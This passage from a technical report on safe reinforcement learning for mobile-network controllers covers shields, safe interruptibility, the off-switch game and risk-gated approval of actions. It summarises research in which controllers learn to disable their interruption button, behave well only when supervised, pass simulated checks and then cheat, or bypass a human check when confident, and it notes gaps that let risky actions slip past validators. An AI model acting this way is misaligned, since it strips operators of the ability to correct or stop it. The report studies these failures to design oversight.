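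With the plain proposed-action record, replacement also did better than projection and intervened less. Projection puts the system at the edge of the safe set, where the next step often has few safe actions left, so one correction leads to another. A shield that always returns a power controller to the maximum could similarly leave it no room to respond when the neighbouring cell fills up. Both tasks are small and reward staying near a safe resting point, so the ranking may not hold for a network.

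### When penalties and masks go wrong

Penalizing an action in states where it is invalid can also make the controller less likely to choose it where it is allowed. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect to the parameters that a neural network shares between states. Each update that makes an invalid action less likely in one state also makes it less likely in others, including states the controller has not yet visited.

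As an extreme case, suppose a controller uses the same parameters for day and night and is at first equally likely to choose sleep or awake. It starts training during the day, when the shield blocks every sleep action. If each blocked proposal lowers the log-odds of sleep by 0.5, ten of them reduce its probability from 50% to 0.7%. At 3 a.m. the shield would allow sleep, but the controller hardly ever proposes it and so never learns that it saves energy. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of a valid action can shrink exponentially in this way. Engineers can reward the controller for keeping its choices varied, but this slows learning. Masking avoids the problem because it keeps the controller from proposing blocked actions, so the controller never has to learn to avoid them.

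A mask scales up the probabilities of the allowed actions by dividing them by their sum. If the policy has put all its probability on a blocked action, that sum is zero and the calculation fails. This happened in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020), where a hard mask produced high rewards very quickly but training collapsed after about 1.5 million steps. A softer mask stayed stable and took half a million steps to reach the level that an unmasked learner reached after four million.

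### What happens without the shield

A controller can perform well behind a shield without learning what the shield prevents. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) examined this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player loses by crashing into the other snake or itself. Their shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next few moves and blocks moves that are too risky.

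Some controllers trained without a shield and some behind a shield that gave no feedback about blocked moves. Others trained behind what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield, which subtracted 100 points for every move it blocked, whether or not the controller had wanted to make it. After training, each controller played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one. These are the results for controllers whose rewards encouraged risky attacks:

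| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four controllers performed about equally well. With it off, the controller that had trained behind a silent shield won 208 fewer games, while the one that had trained without a shield won only 43 fewer. The silent shield had prevented every crash during training, so the controller had none to learn from and couldn't tell that a blocked move was worse than any other.

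Penalties closed only part of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. The shield penalizes a move that could lead to a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded controller actually collides. In a second set of tests, with a controller that mainly collected points and kept its distance, strict penalties reduced collisions considerably compared with no feedback, but the controller trained without a shield was still safer. All the shielded controllers had earned more reward than the unshielded one during training, so high reward during shielded training doesn't show that a controller will be safe without the shield.

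Masks in games can have a similar effect. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) describes a controller for a strategy game that scored 40 on a small map with its mask and 33.5 after the researchers removed the mask. The controller had learned much of the task but attempted invalid moves again. A controller trained with no mask and a penalty of 1 for each invalid move scored 0.

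Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried to train controllers that could eventually work without their shield. They trained them for 5,000 episodes in six grid worlds where the controller sees only part of its surroundings. Each episode could contain at most one violation. In two versions, they phased out the shield after 1,000 episodes, either by removing it all at once or by applying it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0.

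| Version | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal worked far better because the controller occasionally experienced the consequences of its unsafe choices while the shield still stopped most of them. Even after sudden removal, controllers were safer than those that had never had a shield, which seems to contradict the Snake results. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Carr and colleagues let their controllers keep learning after the shield was removed, whereas Könighofer and colleagues tested finished policies. Carr and colleagues' unshielded controllers also often failed to learn the task at all, so they were easier to outperform.

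With gradual removal, an operator deliberately allows some harmful actions. The 27 violations did no harm in a grid world, but each could be an outage on a live network, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator.

A shield may also fail unexpectedly, for example when a software update disables it or load reports stop arriving. If it normally blocks 200 shutdowns a night and the controller has learned only from executed actions, the controller will still propose those shutdowns on the night the shield fails, and the network will carry them out. A shield failure should therefore also stop the controller and switch the network to a fallback policy. Engineers can check whether the controller depends on the shield by counting blocked proposals. If the count stays high after months of training, the controller has not learned to avoid the actions the shield blocks. A low count is less conclusive,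 because dangerous situations may not have come up.

### Do guardrails impede learning?

The complaint that guardrails get in the way of learning combines several effects, and the evidence for them differs.

There is fairly little evidence that a shield slows learning, and most of it comes from shields that were poorly integrated with the learner. The failed runs in Markgraf and colleagues' policy version and the collapse of the hard mask in the puzzle game both disappeared once the researchers changed how the learner handled blocked actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that shielded controllers learned about as fast as unshielded ones or faster. None of these experiments involved a wireless network. Discarding data must slow OnSlicing's learning somewhat, but Liu and colleagues did not measure by how much.

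A shield can also make the final policy worse, a more serious risk that depends on how accurate the shield is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a shield blocks every unsafe action and nothing more than necessary, the controller can eventually do as well as the best policy that obeys the safety rule. In the paper's tests on simulated robot tasks, with the shield left on after training, shielded controllers had no violations and matched or beat the alternatives.

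The 5% load limit on cell sleep is not a shield of this kind. Suppose sleep is safe up to 8% load, and a cell's load is between 5% and 8% for eight quarter-hours a night. If sleeping saves half a kilowatt-hour per quarter-hour, the limit wastes 4 kilowatt-hours per cell per night, or 40 megawatt-hours across 10,000 cells, and the system cannot recover these savings by learning. Outside wireless, Brorholt and colleagues' gravity-well simulation showed a similar loss from a shield with incomplete knowledge. In Snake, the strictest shield made controllers so cautious about collecting points that their opponents sometimes finished first.

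Learning can also become faster, because fewer of the controller's trials end in failure. In one of Carr and colleagues' grid worlds, a controller that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so even random behaviour produced useful examples. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar result in a world with slippery ground and lava. Shielded controllers earned high rewards early in training, while the unshielded one eventually did reasonably well but kept falling into the lava.

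How much a shield speeds up learning depends on how often the blocked actions would have caused failure. In another of Carr and colleagues' worlds, the shield blocked moves that rarely led to a collision, and it hardly affected learning. A shield that protects the only emergency cell in a valley is still worth having, but it would probably not speed up learning either, because emergencies are too rare to interrupt many trials.

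The wireless evidence is limited but mostly favourable. The simulated drone base stations described earlier reached full reliability in half as many episodes with a shield. On OnSlicing's testbed, the predictive fallback prevented most SLA violations during learning without increasing resource use. The experiments on dependence all used games and grid worlds, so there is little direct evidence of how a network controller would behave after losing the shield it trained with.

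## Human intervention that does not distort learning

Engineers also override controllers by hand, for example by waking a sleeping cell to run a test, respond to an alarm or deal with customer complaints. During such an interruption, a person or an outside rule temporarily replaces the controller's action, which affects the controller's rewards. The controller may then learn to avoid whatever prompts engineers to intervene, even if they had no objection to it.

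Suppose a cell can sleep in two ways. Light sleep switches off part of the radio equipment and is worth 7 a night to the operator. Deep sleep switches off nearly all of it and is worth 10. On half of all nights, however, an engineer wakes the cell early for a routine test, and a night of deep sleep is then worth only 2. A controller that averages over these nights values deep sleep at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

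and changes to light sleep. When the tests end, it goes on losing 3 a night until exploration happens to correct the estimate.

The controller can avoid this if it attributes the wake-up to the engineer's action. Its estimates then cover two decisions. At 1:00 it chooses light or deep sleep. At 1:15 a cell in deep sleep can either stay asleep, which is worth 10, or wake, which is worth 2. When the engineer wakes the cell, the software correctly records that waking is worth 2. Staying asleep is still worth 10, so deep sleep keeps its value of 10 at 1:00. However, while the tests continue, the controller averages 6 a night instead of a possible 7.

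*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Because it rains half the time, the robot learns from these interruptions to stay indoors.

### A definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption with three elements. The function *I*(*s*), between 0 and 1, sets how likely state *s* is to trigger an interruption, where the state may include a signal from an engineer's button. The interruption policy *ρ* takes over, for example by waking the cell. The number *θ*ₜ is the probability that the controller obeys the signal at time *t*. If the controller's own policy is *π*, the network carries out

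*π*′(*a*|*s*) = *θ*ₜ*I*(*s*)*ρ*(*a*|*s*) + [1 − *θ*ₜ*I*(*s*)]*π*(*a*|*s*)

Each term gives the probability of action *a* in state *s*. The interruption changes only which action is chosen. The network still responds to "wake" and "stay asleep" as before, so the controller can learn correct values for both.

A controller is safely interruptible if it still learns what would be best were nobody ever to interrupt it again. More exactly, take the situation that the interruptions have led to at time *t*, and suppose they stop at that moment. Let *V*ₜ(*π*) be the value of following the controller's own policy from there and *V*ₜ(*π*\*) the value of the best policy. For any *I* and *ρ*, there must be a series of *θ*ₜ that rises to 1 and for which

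*V*ₜ(*π*\*) − *V*ₜ(*π*) → 0

A weaker version requires only that the average of this difference over time shrinks to zero.

The probability of obeying must start below 1 because interruptions can block exploration. If engineers woke the cell every time it entered deep sleep and the controller always obeyed, it would never observe a full night of deep sleep. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets the probability of obeying to *θ* = 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* counts visits to the state and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the controller ignores 10% of commands after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000.

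An operator could hardly accept an emergency button that fails one time in ten. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer but also leaves fewer chances to learn. In the sleep example, the engineer intervenes on only half the nights, so the controller can obey every time and still learn from the other nights. The difficulty arises only in states where engineers always intervene, and there the operator may not want the controller to gain the experience, for example when it would mean leaving the only emergency cell in a valley asleep.

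### Which learning methods qualify

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the network has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rewards are bounded. The controller must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration fades and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

Q-learning qualifies because it values deep sleep by the better of the two actions at 1:15, which is worth 10, even on nights when the engineer wakes the cell. SARSA uses the action actually taken, which is worth 10 on nights when the cell stays asleep and 2 on nights when the engineer wakes it, so its estimate settles at 6. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, Safe Sarsa, instead uses an action drawn from the controller's own policy. The controller would have left the cell asleep, so the calculation uses 10 even when the engineer wakes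 it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Rewards that follow an interruption therefore affect the policy without first going into an estimate of the next action that could be corrected. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods can easily be made safe. This matters for mobile networks because OnSlicing and Kumar's energy controller both use proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method.

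*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested two neural controllers in a small simulated warehouse. The controller earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step. The shorter route crossed a square where, half the time, an interruption held the controller until the episode ended. On a longer route, it could press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not, but this required changing it to record the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

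Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like SARSA and A2C, does not settle whether intervention distorts learning. They tested a version of SARSA that is on-policy but, like Safe Sarsa, uses the controller's own next action. They also tested evolution strategies, which vary a whole policy and keep the changes that raise total reward. They used a version of the warehouse task and another task in which the controller can collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves are random.

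| Method | Disables the interruption? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| SARSA with the controller's own next action | No | Yes |
| SARSA with the action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The result depends on whether a method's estimate of future rewards includes the changes made to the controller's actions. If it leaves them out, the controller has no reason to disable the interruption, but it also cannot learn that drinking whisky will make its later moves worse.

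Suppose a faulty base station ignores half of all wake commands after deep sleep. If the software records the action the base station executed instead of the one the controller proposed, Q-learning will value deep sleep as though the cell could always wake on command. The controller should learn about this fault, but not about the engineer's tests. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can achieve both by storing the proposed action when the controller should learn from a change to its action, and the executed action when it should not. This works only if the change depends on the action proposed in that state, which excludes a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

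### When an interruption should teach

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the controller has nothing to learn from an interruption. But engineers often intervene because the reward is wrong. Suppose that on half of all nights the cell covers a landing site for a rescue helicopter, and an engineer wakes it because deep sleep would leave the crew without a signal. A safely interruptible controller still assigns deep sleep a value of 10 and chooses it again the next night. If 10,000 cells had the same problem, engineers would have to intervene 5,000 times a night on average, and any cell they missed would stay asleep.

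Engineers can decide whether an interruption should teach by asking whether the controller's action would have done harm if nobody had intervened.

| Why the engineer woke the cell | Would sleep have done harm? | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine test | No | Credit the wake-up to the engineer |
| False alarm | No | Credit the wake-up to the engineer and correct the alarm |
| Helicopter on duty | Yes | Add the harm to the reward, or forbid deep sleep on duty nights |
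| Unexpected crowd | Yes | Add the harm to the reward and event data to the state |

Someone has to supply the reason for waking the cell, because the command is the same in every row. Nobody can infer the reason from the network's measurements either, because the engineer acted before any harm occurred. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal by Riedl and Harrison to continue the interrupted episode in simulation. If a digital twin of the network includes the helicopter, this could mean leaving the cell asleep in the twin and recording the result.

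If the controller recorded its proposed action with the disappointing result of the interruption, it would learn when engineers intervene rather than when deep sleep does harm. The estimated value of deep sleep would fall to 6, and the controller would stop choosing it. But if engineers work only until 2:00 and the state includes the hour, the controller can learn that deep sleep earns a high reward after 2:00.

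Leike and colleagues observed this behaviour in another gridworld. The controller lost 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor was present, as in half of the episodes. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

### Changing the reward or the rules

The operator can instead subtract the harm from the reward whether or not an engineer intervenes. If leaving the helicopter crew without a signal reduces the reward by 8, deep sleep yields 10 on free nights and 2 on duty nights. The average is 6, as in the routine-test example, but now it is correct. If the state also includes the duty roster, the controller can choose deep sleep on free nights and light sleep on duty nights, for an average of 8.5.

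Energy savings can outweigh a penalty, however. If the values of 10 and 7 reflect only energy savings and the price of electricity triples, deep sleep on a duty night is worth 30 − 8 = 22 and light sleep is worth 21. The controller would then choose deep sleep and leave the crew without a signal. A rule that forbids deep sleep on duty nights does not depend on the price. It also takes effect at once, whereas a controller may need many nights to learn from a new penalty. But the rule protects only the landing sites that engineers have listed, while a controller could learn to protect others too from a penalty based on lost emergency coverage.

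Compensation, by contrast, keeps the controller from learning from an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong cite an earlier proposal by Armstrong to give a controller extra reward to make up for an interruption. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, describes the idea as updating the controller as if it had received the reward it expected. If it expected 10 from deep sleep and the engineer's test left it with 2, the software would record 10. This prevents a routine test from lowering the controller's estimate, but if the controller wrongly expected 15, interrupted nights would not correct the error. OnSlicing does something similar when its fallback takes over, estimating what the controller would have earned in the rest of the day.

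Engineers can also teach by comparing actions, without quantifying harm. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, trained a controller that pauses in unfamiliar situations and offers a person two actions. The person picks one, accepts either or rejects both. Later, the person watches pairs of recorded clips of the controller's behaviour and says which is better. The controller learns to imitate these preferences directly instead of maximizing a reward.

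In a gridworld where water destroys the controller, ordinary reinforcement learning lost an average of 2,300 controllers before finding the best route. The most cautious version of Frye and Feige's method lost 0.6 on average and asked for guidance 49 times. In the off-switch task, the controller never chose to press the button in 100 trials, each run after 50 questions. In another task, having the teacher compare longer and longer clips let a controller outperform the teacher, because the teacher only had to recognize a better result.

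The teacher in all these tests was a program that had access to the true reward and never made a mistake. An engineer comparing recordings of two behaviours in a cell may not see that one of them caused congestion three cells away. Frye and Feige limit their method to settings where people already understand the dangers, and they acknowledge that it needs testing with people.

### Several controllers

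Interrupting one controller can also distort what another, uninterrupted controller learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam becomes too afraid to override his own car, although he still can.

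The same can happen with neighbouring cells. Suppose each cell has its own controller. Cell A's controller receives a reward of 10 for sleep if cell B is awake, −10 if both are asleep, and 3 for staying awake. B normally stays awake, but engineers shut it down for repairs in 40% of intervals. If A's controller observes only its own actions, it estimates the value of sleep as 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so it keeps A awake, even after the repairs end. Q-learning does not prevent this, because A's controller cannot attribute the poor results to B's shutdown.

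El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition because the best policy for one controller depends on what the others do. Their definition requires every controller to keep exploring all combinations of states and actions. It also requires that the probability of obeying an interruption does not affect the next update, given the current estimates, state and action.

Controllers that observe everyone's actions can meet these conditions with Q-learning. A's controller would store a value of 10 for sleeping while its neighbour is awake and a separate value of −10 for sleeping while its neighbour is asleep. But the number of joint actions grows quickly, from 128 for seven cells with two actions each to more than two million for 21 cells. Exploration also becomes harder. Under one of the schedules in the paper, with its constant set to 1, each of seven controllers would still ignore 27%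 of interruptions after 10,000 visits to a state. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for the worst case, in which people try to interrupt every controller at every step, and expect faster schedules to work in practice.

Controllers that see only their own actions need a signal whenever someone interrupts any controller. The software then deletes the records from those intervals, which brings A's estimate for sleep back to 10. On a network with applications from several suppliers, every application would have to receive and use the same signal. A's controller would also keep proposing sleep during the repairs because it has learned nothing about them, so a shield that requires at least one awake neighbour would still have to block those proposals.

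Deleting records can introduce a new error. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that if the software removes every transition to a particular state, the controller will learn that the state is unreachable. Their proof requires that, for a given state and action, the label "interrupted" does not depend on the result. Engineers who respond to alarms break this condition. Suppose deep sleep causes an outage on two nights out of ten, and the engineers step in both times, marking those intervals as interrupted. Deleting those intervals leaves records of eight good nights and no outages.

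### Controllers that can affect their own override

A system is steerable if people can stop it, override it or change its goals, and it does not learn to avoid such interventions. AI safety researchers usually call this corrigibility. Yudkowsky describes a corrigible system as one that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes in building it, and he treats interruptibility as one part of the problem.

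A controller that can only put cells to sleep or wake them cannot disable the button engineers use to interrupt it, but it may still influence when they press it. If engineers intervene once 5% of users lose service, a controller that learns from interruptions may learn to keep that figure at 4.9%. An agent built on a language model can call tools that change configurations. If those tools can also change alarm thresholds or access rights, the agent could weaken its own supervision more directly while pursuing an ordinary goal.

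*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In its model, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. The robot tries to maximize the plan's value to the person but is uncertain what that value is.

Suppose an agent thinks a change to a region's antennas has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the operator and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for an engineer who always judges correctly, the change goes ahead only if it is good, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore does better by leaving the decision to the engineer.

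Real engineers make mistakes. If this engineer rejects a good change or approves a bad one with probability *e*, the value of waiting is

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is better than acting at once only if the engineer's error rate, *e*, is below 40%. If the agent is instead 99% sure that the change is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so the agent has a reason to bypass the check even if the engineer errs only 2% of the time. In this example, the agent gains from waiting only if it believes the engineer is wrong less often than its own first guess.

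Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a perfectly rational person and show that the incentive weakens as the person becomes more erratic or the robot more certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, in its model, when the person's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone.

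Designers cannot make the system as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty lowers the value a system can produce, and that the loss grows with the number of options. A network agent that chooses among thousands of settings could lose a lot of value. Their model also covers only one decision, in which the system can learn more only from the person's response. A system with other sources of information might disable the off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

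Another approach is to change the system's goals so that it is indifferent to its off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work by Soares and others found that this can at best make the system indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. An operator therefore has good reason to keep the override out of the system's reach, with separate access rights, whatever its incentives.

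Tests before deployment may not reveal a controller that has learned to avoid intervention. Langlois and Everitt built a task with a flawed reward, in which cheating always scores one point more than doing the job properly. Before the controller works on the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in a simulation and stops it if it cheats there. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and cheated on the real task. Q-learning produced one that cheated in both, so the supervisor stopped it every time. Q-learning received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it exposed the flaw. An operator who approves controllers on a digital twin faces the same risk if training rewards the controllers for passing.

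### A network that changes daily

The proof for Q-learning assumes that an action in a given state always has the same distribution of results. New buildings, phones and travel patterns break this assumption, and so do other controllers that are learning at the same time.

The proof's requirement that learning steps shrink then becomes a handicap. A step of 1/*n* for the *n*th result meets the requirement and makes the estimate a plain average. Suppose a controller has recorded 1,000 nights of deep sleep worth 10 each, and a stadium then opens nearby, so that deep sleep is worth only 2. The average takes about 600 more nights to fall below the 7 that light sleep offers. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate falls below 7 after five nights, but it never settles and the proof no longer applies. In the off-switch task, Langlois and Everitt's modified SARSA became more likely to disable the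 switch late in training, probably because they had used a fixed learning rate. Individual runs also switched back and forth between strategies.

Other conditions are just as hard to meet. A live controller cannot try every action in every state infinitely often, and a shield blocks some actions entirely. The proofs also assume a table with a separate value for each state and action, and El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network may learn too much from the states that interruptions lead to. Rainbow's success in the warehouse suggests that a neural network can still ignore interruptions as it learns, but this is only one result in a tiny world. Orseau and Armstrong extend their theory to a much wider class of environments, but only for an idealized agent and environments without randomness.

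They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as one from 2:00 to 3:00 every night. Operators might well schedule maintenance then, when traffic is low and cell sleep saves the most energy. The operator would want the controller to move users to another cell before the work starts, but a controller that assumed nobody would interrupt it again would not prepare. The schedule should therefore be part of the state, and the controller should learn from it.

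### Evidence from wireless networks

The interruptibility experiments described here all used gridworlds or similarly small tasks. Of the wireless systems described earlier, OnSlicing comes closest to a test, because its fallback repeatedly takes over from a learning controller on real radio equipment. But a rule triggers the takeover, not an engineer, and Liu and colleagues did not examine whether takeovers changed which actions the controller learned to favor, so their results do not settle the question. Other studies may have tested it on wireless networks.

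An operator could test in a simulator whether interruptions distort learning. Two copies of a cell-sleep controller would train on the same traffic, one without interruptions and one with an engineer's wake-up commands at random times. The operator would then stop the interruptions and all learning, and compare how often each copy chose deep sleep in the same states. If the interrupted copy consistently chose it less often over many training runs, the interruptions had distorted its learning. The operator could train a second pair with a harm that engineers enter into the reward, to check that the controller still learns from interventions meant to teach it.

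## Which decisions should wait for a check or a person

Engineers can interrupt a controller to correct a choice it has already made. They can also use a human gate, which holds an action until an engineer approves it, but they cannot do this for every action. If each of 10,000 cells needs a decision every 15 minutes, the network makes 960,000 decisions a day. At one minute per decision, approving them all would take 2,000 engineers working eight-hour shifts.

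### The case against approving everything

Nokia's *The Glass Box Imperative* argues that operators cannot approve each change by hand because networks change faster than people work, are too large, and have parts that affect one another. Nokia sells automation software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports at least part of it.

xApps act within a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each action. An engineer could take several minutes to decide whether to put a cell to sleep, but there are too many cells for people to approve every such decision.

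The argument from coupled effects is less clear-cut. In Nokia's example, software reroutes traffic around a congested link. The radio network and the core each adjust to maintain their own performance, which changes the traffic and causes the software to reroute it again. An engineer reviewing these steps one at a time would probably approve each, so approval would not stop the loop. But coupling also makes mistakes more harmful, and Nokia concedes that autonomy increases the damage a single mistake can do, which is a reason to examine some decisions more closely.

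The usual reply is to require human approval only for risky decisions. Nokia's Oguz Sunay, who co-wrote the essay, takes this view himself in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, where he says he wants human judgment "at the governance and approval layer, rather than at every routine decision". Ericsson likewise writes in a white paper on AI agents that human oversight "will remain essential" as autonomy grows. For fast decisions, engineers can approve limits in advance, such as a power range of 10 to 20 watts, and review only proposals outside them.

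Software then has to recognize a risky decision before any person has seen it. Two proposals from 2026 show how it might do so.

### Guard Rail Validation

Sharma's Guard Rail Validation, the Ericsson proposal behind the emergency-cell example, gives each decision six scores and takes their weighted sum. The table shows the scores for an autonomous rApp's decision to switch off an idle mobile broadband cell.

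| What the software scores | Range | Weight | Idle broadband cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of the action | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 (read data) to 4 (shut down) | 1 | 3 (deactivate) |
| Most critical service affected | 1 (sensors) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| Autonomy of the agent | 0 (only advises) to 2 (acts alone) | 1 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing the action | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1 | 1 (delayed) |
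| Pattern of recent decisions | 0 (normal) to 2 (back and forth, or many agents at once) | 1.5 | 0 |

The total is 10 out of a possible 21. It determines which of four checks the decision has to pass. If only the service changes, the same action falls into three different levels:

| Level | Total | Check | Switching off one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–4 | None; the software carries out the action and logs it | – |
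| Medium | 5–8 | Comparison with limits set by the operator | Sensors: 8.5 |
| High | 9–12 | One independent validator | Broadband: 10; low-delay services: 11.5 |
| Critical | 13 or more | A vote, normally among three validators | Emergency: 13 |

The sensor cell's total of 8.5 falls between two of the printed ranges. The procedure compares totals with the minimum for each level, and 8.5 is below the minimum for the next level, so the cell stays at medium.

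A validator is a second model, a set of rules or another piece of software that judges the proposal using its own information. It returns "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". At the critical level, two of three validators must normally agree with the proposal, or all three for an emergency service. None of the four levels routinely sends a decision to a person. The system notifies an engineer if it blocks an action, or if a validator is uncertain and the operator has chosen to have such cases passed on.

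The emergency cell's total of 13 matches the scores in Sharma's walkthrough. It equals the critical threshold, although Sharma writes that it exceeds it. If the rApp were supervised instead of autonomous, or if the cell could return to service immediately, the total would be 12 and a single validator would decide. If that were the rule-based validator, which looks only at traffic, the system would switch off the emergency cell. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another level, and recommends first running the system in a logging-only mode to adjust the thresholds.

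Gaps in the operator's records also lower the total. In a network without slices, the software defaults to broadband and gives the emergency cell only a 10. If the software doesn't recognize the target of an action, it scores the action as an ordinary configuration change, which is worth 1 instead of 3. If engineers haven't written a limit for a setting, the medium-level check lets any value pass and logs a note.

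Sharma's rules for missing validators contradict one another. One rule sends high and critical decisions to the operator when no validator is available. Others let a critical decision with too few answers fall back to a single validator, and a high one without a suitable validator fall back to the comparison with limits. The operator should adopt the first rule, because under the others a fault that took validators offline would weaken the checks just when the network was already in trouble.

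Voting helps only to the extent that the validators make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions, independently of the others. At least two of three then approve a harmful action 2.8% of the time, and all three do so 0.1% of the time. But if all three consult the same site database and it omits the emergency cell, they will probably all be wrong. Requiring a unanimous vote also blocks more harmless actions. If each validator independently rejects 10% of them, 27% are blocked.

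Sharma lists known attacks on network AI and matches each to the part of the design meant to stop it, then does the same for legal duties. For example, a compromised agent cannot pass off a shutdown as a harmless data request, because the software looks up the type of action itself. The analysis is reasonable, but Sharma states that there is no empirical evaluation, so it is unknown how long the checks take or how many harmless actions they block.

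### When exploration looks like a fault

The score for recent decisions could also interfere with learning. Sharma does not work through this case, so this is a deduction from the published scores.

Suppose an autonomous controller changes the transmit power of one broadband cell. The action touches one element (1), changes a configuration (1), affects broadband (3), comes from an agent that acts alone (2) and is immediately reversible (0). The total is 7, so the software compares the new power with the operator's limits and makes the change. If the controller then moves the power back within a set time, the software labels this oscillation and adds 2 × 1.5 = 3. The new total of 10 requires an independent validator.

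A controller searching for the best power level has to try values on both sides of the current one. If it moves up or down at random, and the time window covers its previous four moves, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them went in the opposite direction from the new move. Nearly every trial would need a validator, even if every value lay safely between 10 and 20 watts. Repeated changes in the same direction add only 1.5 and stay at the medium level. A controller that raised the power step by step would therefore face weaker checks than one that tested a value and went back.

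Ordinary operation can trigger the same rule. If a cell goes to sleep at 1:00 and the controller wakes it at 5:00, the wake-up counts as an oscillation under a six-hour window. An immediately reversible wake-up scores 8 without this label and 11 with it, so an action that restores capacity has to wait for a validator. Rollback also reverses an earlier change, so SlicePlanner would probably trigger the rule each time it restored the old settings.

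Sharma allows separate policies for each agent, so the operator can shorten the window or reduce the weight for a particular controller. But a looser rule would also miss a broken or compromised controller that produces the same sequence as an exploring one. The published exemption for planned operations covers only bursts, in which many agents act on the same element, and not oscillation. It might be better for engineers to approve a range and a schedule of trials in advance. The software could then ignore reversals within that plan and treat others as suspicious. It could also let any controller return to the last setting known to work.

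Sharma proposes a lighter version for the fast xApps, because they have no time to consult validators. It compares each action with stored limits and sends anything outside them to the slower system. It checks for oscillation only afterwards. Exploration within the limits could continue, but engineers might receive a stream of alerts about it.

### Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation

A decision that was safe when a validator approved it may be unsafe by the time it reaches the network. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) addresses this problem with a design called Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation (PRGA), which puts software called the executor between a planning agent, typically built on a language model, and the network.

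Suppose the agent proposes to put a cell to sleep. The executor first checks what it can without asking anyone. It rejects the proposal if the agent's picture of the network is more than 30 seconds old, or if a reversible action comes without a valid way to undo it. In the basic version, it then calculates its own risk score:

*r* = 0.3*k* + 0.3*a* + 0.2*c* + 0.2*u*

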